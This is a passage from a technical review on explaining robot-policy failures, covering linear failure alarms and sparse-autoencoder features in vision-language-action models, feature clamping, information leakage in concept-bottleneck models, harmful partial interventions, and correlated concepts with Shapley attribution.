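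These contributions explain why the alarm's score is high, not why the robot failed. "Bowl grasped" contributes 0.90 because the robot has no bowl, which is a result of the failure. Changing its value in the formula from 0 to the usual 0.30 would lower the score to −0.6, perhaps low enough to silence the alarm, but the gripper would still be empty. Unlike the concept values in a concept-bottleneck model, the alarm's inputs aren't used to choose the action, so changing them can't affect the robot.

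Because contributions are measured against an average frame, a large one may just reflect the stage of the task. At the start of a normal attempt, for example, the robot hasn't picked up the bowl yet, so "bowl grasped" contributes the same 0.90. MIND's explanation partly allows for this by also listing what a successful episode would have shown by that step.

In a real OpenVLA failure with a black bowl, the alarm went off 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30 per cent of the evidence, and a forward movement for 13 per cent. The largest share, 32 per cent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. Their inactivity shows that something was unusual but gives little indication of what it was.

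The exact split applies only to the linear alarm. Ahmed and colleagues scored π0.5's simulation episodes with a tree-based alarm. Some of their best OpenVLA results come from a "fused" alarm that takes the highest of three scores, only one of which is the plain linear score. Explaining those alarms would require another way of dividing up the score.

### Detecting a failure and diagnosing it

After an alarm, a language model writes a short note about what went wrong. The model receives the instruction, the periods when each named concept was on, and the largest contributions, but no images. The researchers then compare the failure type in the note with the type recorded by the simulator, or with automatic labels on the physical robot. They also try a simple mechanical rule that picks a failure type from the same inputs.

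| Policy and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, full activations | Failure type right, note | Failure type right, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 | 0.91 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | 0.988 | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.70 | 0.74 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
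| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 | not given |

Detection works well in simulation. For π0.5, the researchers moved and rotated objects until about 30 per cent of attempts failed. In new episodes, the alarm caught 99 per cent of failures, a median of 10 steps after they began, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful episodes. A rule based on elapsed time fired a median of 158 steps after the failure began, so the alarm wasn't simply reacting to attempts that took too long. The named features did about as well as the full activations, so limiting the alarm to them reduced accuracy little, if at all.

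Diagnosis is much less reliable than detection. The note gave the right failure type for 15 of the 48 OpenVLA failures, and for only 2 of 19 on the Spatial tasks, where detection was perfect. Detection can work even when diagnosis doesn't because it needs only some consistent difference between failed and successful attempts, such as "bowl grasped" never coming on. That difference could appear whether the robot missed the bowl, closed the gripper too early or went to the wrong object, so it may not distinguish these failures.

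On the physical robot, the main detection results for both tasks are compatible with chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14 per cent of their frames showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA. One of several other alarms designed in advance reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the stove task, detecting 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes. But Ahmed and colleagues report this alarm because it was the best of the group, so 0.84 is probably somewhat optimistic.

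### Stable explanations and wrong diagnoses

The researchers refitted the OpenVLA alarm 20 times on resampled data (a method called the bootstrap) to check whether the explanations depend on the particular episodes used for training. The concept with the largest contribution stayed among the top three in a median of 90 to 95 per cent of the refits, which is a looser test than requiring it to stay first. Consistency also doesn't show that the alarm identifies the type of failure, because it can give most weight to the same symptom each time without doing so.

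The notes also match the record fairly well. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of the language model's answers about the grasp, the hold, the placement and the motion agreed with the record, and the language model labelled 11 of 12 successful attempts normal. Most of the errors must therefore come from the record or from how the language model draws a conclusion from it. The comparison with the simple rule doesn't clearly show which, because the prompt included the rule's answer and the language model repeated it for 41 of the 48 failures.

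Ahmed and colleagues attribute the wrong diagnoses to the list of concepts, which they say doesn't cover the task stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. They add that, for π0.5 in simulation, those stages can't be read linearly from the action expert. Wen and colleagues' list had the same kind of gap, with no entry for whether the microwave had already run. But missing concepts don't explain every error. On the stove task, the list included a concept for holding the lid, but the features named for it fired briefly when the hand was empty. As a result, the note was often wrong about whether the robot had never grasped the lid or had failed to place it. Cutting the record down to the best feature for each concept raised the number of correct notes from one to three out of eight, so some of the recorded features were making the diagnosis worse.

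Even a correct failure type, such as "never grasped the bowl", describes what happened but not why. Nobody has tested whether a robot failed because it closed its gripper early rather than because it misjudged the bowl's position. Testing this would require replaying the failed run with the suspected feature changed.

### Features that predict an action and features that cause it

The researchers did "clamp" features in runs that weren't failing, holding a feature at 1.5 times its highest value in training at every step while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. In 12 of 14 tests, the arm moved in the direction the feature's name described. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Where the researchers measured distance, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from its usual position after 20 steps. Clamping other features or random directions had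 almost no effect. In the remaining two tests, both of downward movement, the share rose from about 35 per cent to 68 and 54 per cent.

The 14 tests cover seven movements, some in more than one set of tasks. They don't include closing the gripper or any state concept such as "bowl grasped", so they don't directly support the early-closure diagnosis. In one case, pushing along a single feature for movement along −x raised the share of steps in that direction from 8 to 99 per cent, but pushing along the sum of all the features with that name raised it only to 20 per cent. MIND adds the contributions of features that share a name, even though they may affect the policy differently.

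In π0.5, clamping a feature named for movement along +x reduced that movement instead of increasing it, from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. The feature was named correctly, since it activated in normal runs when the arm was about to move along +x. Ahmed and colleagues computed the gradient for each action, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase that action. Every named feature they tested pointed partly against the gradient for its own action, as did probes trained with labels.

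A number inside a network can predict the direction of a robot's action even though increasing it pushes the action the opposite way. Suppose two such numbers, h₁ and h₂, both equal the planned movement p in every normal run, and later layers compute the action as 3h₂ − h₁. The action is then 2p, so h₁ always has the same sign as the action. But raising h₁ while leaving h₂ alone reduces the action. Because the two numbers always change together in recorded data, only an intervention can reveal that they have opposite effects.

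The features that did push the π0.5 arm along +x had the opposite problem. Of the 20 features most closely aligned with the gradient, 14 were associated with movement along −x, but so loosely that none could earn the name. Clamping one of them raised the share of steps along +x from 36 to 100 per cent. (It also reduced the task's success rate from 100 per cent to zero.)

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name still identifies the quantity through which π0.5 acts, because clamping the feature moves the arm along the right axis. The sign matters a great deal for explaining or repairing a failure, but not for an alarm, which only needs features that predict what will happen. An engineer who saw too little movement along +x and strengthened the feature with that name would make the problem worse.

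Other interventions show that a feature can affect a policy without explaining a particular failure. Jin and colleagues switched off single features and measured how often the policy still succeeded. In OpenVLA, switching off features whose activity changed around events such as a grasp lowered the average success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent, while switching off randomly chosen features made no difference. In π0.5's backbone, switching off any single feature had little effect. In its action expert, switching off one of the features selected for their activity usually reduced success almost to zero. Switching off features selected for an event in one task reduced success nearly as much in other tasks. Jin and colleagues conclude that the action expert is broadly sensitive to these features, which doesn't show that the features are specific to an event.

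### Are the features general or memorised?

A feature can explain failures in new situations only if it means the same thing there. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, concluded that most features don't. They classified a feature as general if it responded to a meaningful event across varied episodes, and as memorised if it belonged to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. For π0.5 trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, 97 per cent of features in the backbone were memorised. The figure was 99.6 per cent for OpenVLA and 89 per cent for π0.5 trained on DROID, a more varied collection of recordings from real robots.

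Some of the general features were clearly useful. One activated when the gripper was lined up above an object, and strengthening it made the robot hover there without grasping. But Swann and colleagues found that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect when strengthened, and they note that a predictive feature is not necessarily causal.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that the high share of memorised features depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens at each moment before training the autoencoder, and a person judged each feature's meaning from the episodes in which it fired. MIND keeps tokens separate and tests each feature's name on new episodes. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this produces many general features.

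Some independent evidence suggests that averaging loses information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's approximation. When they averaged over the action tokens first, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the approximation captured more than 95 per cent of the variance. Another VLA worked equally well with or without averaging. Swann and colleagues consider a moment in time the natural unit for robot data, since each moment pairs an observation with an action. They tried a less averaged version, with one vector for each camera and one for each word, and found its features harder to interpret. That version still averaged all the patches of an image, so it doesn't directly contradict MIND's results.

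The way Swann and colleagues counted also affects their result. They labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For LIBERO, the logit of the probability that a feature is general is

−4.20 + 1.89·o + 1.80·c + 0.52·a − 0.36·r,

where o is how many times the feature comes on in each episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes where it is active, a is its average peak strength, and r is the fraction of the episode for which it stays on each time. One feature marked the robot's starting position and came on once in 73 per cent of episodes. Its logit is −1.02, a probability of 27 per cent, so the classifier called it memorised. A feature that came on once in every single episode would also count as memorised unless its peak strength averaged about 1 or more, compared with 0.037 for the starting-position feature. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they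 probably undercounted general features, and they put more trust in the comparison between datasets than in the percentages themselves. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics, along with three others, to classify features in several robot models.

MIND's counts don't show that most features are general either. For each set of OpenVLA tasks, at most 59 of the 16,384 features kept a name in new episodes, apparently not counting features that mark objects in parts of the image. That is less than 0.4 per cent, compared with the 0.45 per cent that Swann and colleagues classified as general. An unnamed feature isn't necessarily memorised, because its meaning may be missing from the list of concepts. MIND named far more features in π0.5, about a fifth of those in the action expert, but some of these names may not have held in new episodes. The two results are compatible, because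 a VLA may have enough general features to support an alarm even if most of its features are specific or unexplained.

It is also unclear how well the names would apply in other surroundings. MIND's strictest test on OpenVLA used a task held out from every part of the method. But in two of the three sets of tasks, Spatial and Object, all ten tasks share the same basic scene, so a feature specific to that scene could still pass. Grant and colleagues raise a related concern, that every learned feature combines an object with its usual location. When they replayed the activations from one grasp on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 attempts. A feature named "gripper near bowl" might likewise mean "gripper near the bowl's usual location". MIND's π0.5 experiments in simulation are some evidence against this, because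 many names still held when the researchers moved objects by up to 13 centimetres. They didn't move objects in this way for OpenVLA, so the question remains open for that model.

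## Theory and tests of leakage in concept values

A sparse-autoencoder feature named "gripper near bowl" may also depend on where the bowl usually stands. Values in a concept-bottleneck model can have the same problem. Developers train each value on labels for its concept, which makes it indicate whether the concept is present but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information. This leakage complicates diagnosis because correcting a value also erases any other information it carried.

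### How a hidden signal gets into a concept value

Suppose the microwave robot has only two concepts, "door open" and "bread inside microwave". As in the real task, the door is closed and the bread is inside both just before heating, when the right skill is "set the switch", and just after, when it is "open the microwave". The camera images show the switch, but neither concept describes its position.

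In joint training, the model can make up for the missing concept by giving "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.58 before heating and 0.62 afterwards, both of which a person would read as "present". The usual loss for a concept that is present is −ln ĉ, which is 0.545 at 0.58 and 0.478 at 0.62. If the two moments are equally common, using 0.58 for one of them instead of 0.62 for both adds only 0.033 to the average concept loss. A decision rule that can't tell the moments apart has to guess, at an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A rule that can tell them apart perfectly from the two values avoids that loss, so using different values lowers the total loss L_Y + λ·L_C whenever λ is below about 21.

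Now suppose that when the door is closed, a decision tree chooses "set the switch" if the bread value is at most 0.60 and "open the microwave" otherwise.

| Moment | "Door open" | "Bread inside" | Right skill | Tree's choice | Choice with bread set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before heating | 0.05 | 0.58 | Set the switch | Set the switch | Open the microwave |
| After heating | 0.05 | 0.62 | Open the microwave | Open the microwave | Open the microwave |
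| After heating, poor light | 0.05 | 0.59 | Open the microwave | Set the switch | Open the microwave |

Before heating, replacing 0.58 with the true value of 1 removes the signal, and the robot takes out cold bread. In poor light, the same correction repairs a wrong decision, even though the model had correctly located the bread in the microwave and was wrong about whether it had been heated. Because the correction works, a developer might wrongly conclude that the robot had failed to detect the bread. Improving the bread detector would make the policy worse, because a perfect detector would give 1 both before and after heating, and the tree would always open the microwave.

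A correction that changes the outcome therefore doesn't prove that the model misread the named concept. In the Heat-Bread case from Wen and colleagues, raising a bread value from just below its threshold also corrected the choice. That alone isn't evidence of leakage, because the threshold may just separate "present" from "absent". One could test this by checking whether the threshold separates training frames with bread in the microwave from those without it, or mainly divides the frames with bread by which skill comes next.

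### Early findings and leakage scores

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced each concept value. They found that a model could predict a concept accurately while relying on features other than that concept's own. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that Margeloiu and colleagues found independent training worked best, while joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information.

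The other paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, showed that continuous concept values let the decision rule use information about other concepts or about the answer. This account comes from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). Values rounded to 0 or 1 can leak too, but only by being wrong some of the time. For example, the model could mark the bread as absent until the heating is done.

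Later work defines leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and is zero when the two are unrelated. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms, where C_i is the true concept, Ĉ_i the model's representation of it, and Y the right answer:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for another concept j.

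In the two closed-door moments of the microwave example, the true bread value is always 1 and gives no information about the skill. The model's values of 0.58 and 0.62 identify the skill completely, so the task leakage is 0.693 nats.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one score for task leakage and another for inter-concept leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both for four kinds of model, with one training run each. A standard concept-bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage, and a model that estimates a probability distribution for each concept scored about 0.108 and 0.041. An energy-based model scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the concept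 values explain the model's decisions.

A score based on these differences can also miss leakage when a value is often wrong about its concept. The errors reduce the value's information about the answer, which can cancel out what it gained through leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses the stricter condition that the value should give no further information about the image once the true concept is known.

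Researchers can only estimate such quantities with real images, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses synthetic data in which the answer depends on the true concepts and a separate leakage term. The experimenter controls how much of the input enters each, so a good measure should rise and fall with the leakage setting.

### Training a value to carry only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that standard training does not impose a real bottleneck. Standard training only requires z_j, the number from which the model computes the value of concept j, to contain enough information to predict that concept. z_j could encode the entire image and still meet this requirement.

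The minimal concept-bottleneck model adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that z_j carries about the image beyond the concept. Under the model's assumptions, the penalty becomes the squared distance between z_j and a fixed target, which is 3 for a yes-or-no concept that is present and −3 for one that is absent. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to z_j. On the same scale, bread values of 0.58 and 0.62 correspond to about 0.32 and 0.49, so the noise would be much larger than the difference between them. The model would then confuse the two moments, but a developer could trace the failure to the missing concept.

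The penalty also makes it clearer which value a correction should use. If the decision rule receives z_j itself, a true value of 1 corresponds to an infinite z_j, so researchers usually use the 95th percentile of the observed values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". This wouldn't prevent the harm in the microwave example, since a high percentile of the bread values would probably also be above 0.60.

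Galliamov and colleagues penalise information differently. Their training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C),

where C stands for the model's concept values, Z for the internal representation behind them, and β for the strength of the penalty. The last term discourages all information about the image, including information about the concepts themselves, while the middle term rewards information about the answer. The hidden signal in the bread value is information about the answer, so this training could keep it and discard harmless details instead.

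On bird photographs, both versions of the method improved species accuracy for all seven models tested, for example from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for a jointly trained model. On a dataset of animal photographs, accuracy rose in six of 14 comparisons and fell in seven. Galliamov and colleagues also report lower leakage and more predictable interventions. Leakage itself often makes a model more accurate, so the accuracy gains are not evidence for either result.

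### Giving a model wrong values on purpose

If a decision depends on the concept values, supplying true values should improve it and supplying false ones should make it worse. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested both predictions in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, using photographs of birds, animals and faces. They compared a standard concept-bottleneck model, a concept embedding model (which represents each concept by a list of numbers), and their own variant of the standard model.

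The variant trains the network's filters, units that respond to visual patterns, to form distinct groups. An "integrity score", √(GC·CC), combines two measures. Coherence (GC) is high when the filters in a group respond to the same concept, and coverage (CC) is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. On the bird data, the score was 0.50 for the standard model, 0.36 for the embedding model and 0.62 for the new variant, although all three predicted about 91 per cent of the concepts correctly.

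The new variant gained more from true concept values than the embedding model did, and lost more from false ones. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that less information was bypassing its concepts. But the variant's gain from true values only approached that of the standard model, even though the standard model had a lower integrity score on all three datasets. The score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model responds to corrections. Each result also comes from a single training run.

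Huang and colleagues caution that their test doesn't directly measure leakage. It can detect information that bypasses the concept values on its way to the decision, but not information leaked through the values themselves. For example, the microwave tree would respond strongly to a changed bread value even though that value leaks.

The researchers also hid the backgrounds of the pictures. The standard model's concept accuracy on birds fell from 90.8 to 85.3 per cent, and its species accuracy fell from 65.3 to 36.0 per cent. Its concept values may have carried background information that helped identify the species, but a few extra concept errors per picture could also have caused the drop in species accuracy. One example points more directly to leakage. When the researchers hid parts of a bird that showed certain concepts, the model's scores for several of those concepts rose, and it still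 predicted the right species.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models need some leakage when their concept lists are incomplete, as most are. With a list of only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of species correctly. A hybrid model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

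Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation into a part C̄_i that a correction changes and a residual R_i that it does not change. R stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain the information about the answer that the image has and the true concepts lack.
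- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

In the microwave example, the model has no separate residual alongside the bread value, so correcting that value overwrites the heating signal it also carries. If the model stored the heating signal in another number, correcting the bread value could leave the signal intact.

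To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training loss a term L_int, the error on the answer when every concept is set to its true value. Corrections improved the large hybrid model's accuracy only when it was trained with this term. The term also made the hybrid model's use of concepts more like the independent model's. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched the independent model's, compared with 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts and 2.0 for a hybrid model trained without L_int.

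This is a good case for tolerating leakage in a classifier, but leakage makes individual failures harder to explain. In a linear rule, hundreds of small contributions from the residual's unnamed numbers can outweigh five large ones, and nobody can check those numbers against the image. If correcting every listed concept doesn't repair a decision, the fault may lie in the rule or in the residual. Even when correcting one concept repairs the decision, the correction may only have outweighed an error in the residual.

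Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a good response to corrections can reveal little about the original values. He trained an ordinary network with L_int but no loss for predicting concepts, and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond well to corrections, although those neurons predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.81.

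### When a true value makes the decision worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga among them, found that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average loss after correcting S while holding the residual fixed, and R_∅ is the average loss before any correction. A correction is harmful if η(S) > 0 and safe if η(S) ≤ 0.

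They prove that for every ε > 0 and M > 0, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency is off by less than ε, and correcting the listed concepts raises the average loss by more than M. The proof constructs such a case. Let a listed concept C and an unlisted fact U be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the right answer be Y = C + 3U. The model's estimate of C, written Ĉ, is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its residual Z records whether U differs from Ĉ, rather than U itself. The decision rule computes U from Z and Ĉ.

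Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, but the model estimates Ĉ = 0. Since U equals the estimate, Z = 0. The rule correctly computes U = 0 and outputs 0 instead of 1, for a squared error of 1. When someone corrects Ĉ to 1, Z stays at 0, so the rule now computes U = 1 and outputs 4, for a squared error of 9. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

If the error rate is p and the factor is b instead of 3, the harm is (b² − 1)·p. The shortfall in sufficiency is −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does, but a large enough b can still make the harm arbitrarily large. The theorem doesn't cover exact sufficiency, which in this construction would require a model that never misreads C and so never needs correcting.

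After the correction, the model is wrong in the same 10 per cent of cases, but its errors are larger. For a robot choosing among skills, this would mean replacing one wrong skill with another, which could be more or less dangerous. It would also mislead a developer in the opposite direction from the bread example. The model did misread C, but correcting C doesn't repair the decision, so the developer might wrongly rule C out.

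Verghese and colleagues also give a condition that rules out harm. For every set S of corrected concepts and every further concept i, correcting i must not raise the average loss:

R_{S∪{i}} − R_S ≤ 0.

If this always holds, no partial or complete correction is harmful, whatever the order. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the loss could rise slightly after a large fall and still be below its starting point. It also concerns averages, so a correction could still worsen an individual decision.

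A second training term, L_mono, penalises any increase in loss when one more concept is corrected. Verghese and colleagues tested it on bird photographs with 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting them all lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 per cent of the orders still passed through a harmful intermediate state. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4 per cent and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy before correction was about 78 per cent throughout.

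These harms are common but very small. The researchers counted any increase above 10⁻⁸ as a harm. A rise of 0.0054 corresponds to a drop of about half a per cent in the probability the model typically gives to the right species. Such averages can hide larger effects on individual pictures.

Correcting the concept values also helped very little. With L_int, supplying all 50 true values lowered the loss by only 0.0019, even though the model's own values had a mean squared error of 0.156, which left much to correct. Either gains and losses on individual pictures nearly cancelled out, or the model relied mostly on its residual. If it relied mostly on its residual, misread concepts would explain few of its failures.

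In simulated data with five listed concepts, 84 per cent of correction orders were harmful without either training term. Correcting all five did more harm when the answer depended more on unlisted concepts. A robot whose list omits "the microwave has run" therefore has a greater risk of harmful corrections, at least if its concept values or a side channel carry the missing information.

### Inspecting a decision tree for leakage

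Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) proposed using trees to look for leakage, in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The idea suits a policy like Wen and colleagues' because a tree displays every threshold it uses. A true yes-or-no concept has only two values, so a decision path needs to test it at most once. If a path asks whether the bread value is above 0.30 and later whether it is above 0.60, the tree is using distinctions that the true concept doesn't contain. (In a tree with history, the current and previous values count as separate concepts.)

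Wen and colleagues publish drawings of their trees, so a reader can look for repeated tests without retraining anything. A repeated test doesn't prove leakage, because the tree may be using the model's uncertainty about the concept rather than information about something else. A tree can also use leaked information with a single test, as the invented microwave tree does.

To help find these cases, a developer could round each concept value to 0 or 1, using the cut-off that best matches that concept's labels, and fit a new tree. The developer could then examine situations that only the original tree handles correctly, to see whether their concept values carry hidden information. Rounding every concept at 0.5 would be less informative, because the best cut-off may differ between concepts.

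### Skill training on the robot

Wen and colleagues penalise concept values that fail to predict the right skill, which could encourage leakage. Their training minimises L_concept + λ·L_skill, where L_skill is this penalty. A larger λ gives more weight to the skill, whereas in Koh and colleagues' joint loss it gives more weight to the concepts. The table shows completion rates, in per cent, for trees with history.

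| λ | Fruits-Snacks | Heat-Bread | Cola | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.56 ± 5.54 | 78.00 ± 2.84 | 90.00 ± 0.00 | 44.00 ± 12.35 |
| 0.05 | 97.14 ± 2.54 | 76.86 ± 1.40 | 95.33 ± 3.17 | 58.91 ± 10.45 |
| 0.1 | 94.92 ± 6.22 | 84.57 ± 4.64 | 95.11 ± 4.48 | 58.55 ± 6.34 |
| 0.2 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 80.57 ± 10.29 | 90.44 ± 4.61 | 70.91 ± 11.33 |
| 0.5 | 96.83 ± 4.38 | 78.29 ± 17.94 | 73.78 ± 5.10 | 66.55 ± 14.25 |
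| 1.0 | 92.38 ± 4.86 | 74.00 ± 14.04 | 75.11 ± 4.13 | 80.36 ± 5.06 |

The rise on Coffee and the fall on Cola are both much larger than the spread between training runs. The individual figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Wen and colleagues report each entry at its best maximum depth between 4 and 10. For Coffee the best depth was always 10, whereas the main results used 7.

Wen and colleagues suggest that skill training helps on Coffee because the task's stages look alike, but that it can "over-distort the concept space" in easier tasks. Leakage would fit this account. On Coffee, the concept values may have come to indicate the stage of the task as well as their named concepts. On Cola, the extra information may have fitted the five training runs but not new ones.

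Skill training could also have made the Coffee concepts more accurate. Some of the copied concept labels were probably wrong, and learning to predict the skill labels, which came from the expert sequence, could partly compensate for those errors. The fall on Cola could come from less accurate concept values, even if those values carry no useful hidden information. Completion rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

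A better test would use new frames with concept labels checked by a person, and group frames that have the same true concept values, both current and previous, but require different skills. Within a group, the true values give no information about which skill is right, so if the model's values predict it better at λ = 1.0 than at λ = 0, the skill loss has caused leakage. Measuring concept accuracy at each λ would show whether better perception also contributed. Running each tree on the true values would be less conclusive, since a fall in performance could mean that the tree had relied on leakage or only that it had adapted to the predictor's usual errors.

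Heat-Bread allows a simpler test that needs no new labels. Without history, the true concept values allow a completion rate of at most 57 per cent. If a tree without history exceeded this limit after strong skill training, it would have to be using information beyond those concepts. Wen and colleagues' published tree without history stayed well below the limit, and they varied λ only for trees with history. Neither result shows whether such leakage occurs.

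## Theory and tests of correlated concepts

Two concept values can also carry the same information without leakage. The concept list for the bread task contains both "bread inside microwave" and "object inside microwave". Bread is the only thing the robot puts in the microwave, so at every step the two concepts are either both true or both false. If the policy gets both wrong and chooses the wrong skill, it may be unclear which error caused the failure, or whether it makes sense to single one out.

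The list from Wen and colleagues has other overlaps. "Object on plate" and "plate contains object" mean practically the same thing, and "bread on plate" has the same value as both unless something else ends up on the plate.

### Where the correlation comes from

Some concepts are correlated in the world, which isn't a fault in the model. For example, if bread is in the microwave, then an object is in the microwave, and in this task the reverse is also true.

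A concept predictor can also use the same visual cue for two concepts and therefore misread both at once. Wen and colleagues' predictor computes both microwave values from the same 512 numbers. Fitting both to the same labels would push them towards the same weighted sum, so glare on the microwave door could lower both. (The labels may have differed slightly, because the vision-language model judged each concept separately and answered "false" when unsure. It could have been sure that something was in the microwave but not that it was bread.)

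If two concepts always have the same value in the training data, a decision rule may be able to use either one, and the data can't determine which it should depend on.

### The same decisions with different blame

Suppose a linear rule chooses "close the microwave" when its score is above 1.5. The values for bread and object are both usually 0.8 at this step, but now both are 0.3. As with MIND's linear alarm, a value's contribution is its weight times its distance from the usual value. Three sets of weights give the following results:

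| Weights (bread, object) | Score now | Contributions | Score with bread set to 1 | Score with object set to 1 | Score with both set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.6 | (−1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| (0, 2) | 0.6 | (0, −1) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The three rules make the same decisions whenever the two values agree, but the correcting set is the bread value alone for the first rule, both values for the second, and the object value alone for the third.

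Training often chooses the weights by penalising their size, a criterion unrelated to bread. A penalty on the squared weights is 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but only 2 for (1, 1), so it favours an even split. A penalty on the absolute weights is 2 for all three pairs, so it favours none of them. Wen and colleagues' linear rule for this task has nonzero weights for an average of 19 of its 22 inputs, so it probably splits the credit for some facts among several overlapping concepts.

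Each test in a decision tree uses only one concept. Suppose a tree tests whether the bread value is at most 0.5 but never tests the object value. If both values are 0.3, raising the bread value can repair the decision, but raising the object value has no effect. An equally accurate tree could test the object value instead, and the same misreadings would then lead to the opposite diagnosis. When two tests separate the training examples equally well, scikit-learn, the software that Wen and colleagues used, picks one at random. In practice the two values will differ slightly, and a trivial difference can decide which concept the tree tests.

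A tree can therefore leave a concept out of a decision path simply because it uses an equivalent one. Wen and colleagues measure a concept's importance by its share of the tests on decision paths. They found that similar concepts were most important with and without history, and they take this as a sign that the trees depend on stable, meaningful concepts. But a concept gets an importance of zero if the tree uses an equivalent one in its place. The Heat-Bread trees used 5.6 of the 11 concepts on average, and the measure doesn't distinguish unused concepts that were irrelevant from those that were redundant.

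### Copies from the previous step

A policy that receives values from two successive steps has two similar versions of every concept. At the first step of Wen and colleagues' tasks, the two versions are identical.

Later, a concept's current and previous values differ only when something has changed. In Heat-Bread, the bread is in the microwave when the robot chooses its third, fourth, fifth and sixth skills. The true current and previous values for "bread inside microwave" therefore differ at the third step, just after the bread goes in, and at the seventh, just after it comes out. They agree at the other five. If a robot chose a skill several times a second, the two values would agree much more often, because most facts would stay the same from one choice to the next.

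### Shapley values and the unused twin

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the input values, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its average output. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in random order, and crediting each with the change in the expected output at the moment it appears. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

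φ_j = Σ_S [|S|!·(k − |S| − 1)!/k!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

Here k is the number of concepts, S runs over every group of concepts that doesn't contain j, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the concepts in S are known.

Two versions make different assumptions about the unknown values. The marginal (or interventional) version draws them from their overall distribution, ignoring the known values. The conditional (or observational) version draws them only from cases that match the known values.

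For example, the rule with weights (2, 0) has an expected output of 1.6 when neither value is known and 0.6 when both are, which leaves a difference of −1 to divide.

- **Marginal.** Learning that the object value is 0.3 doesn't change the expected bread value, so the expected output stays at 1.6. The object value gets 0 and the bread value gets −1.
- **Conditional.** The two values always agree, so an object value of 0.3 implies a bread value of 0.3, and the expected output falls to 0.6. Whichever value comes first gets −1 and the other gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each gets −0.5.

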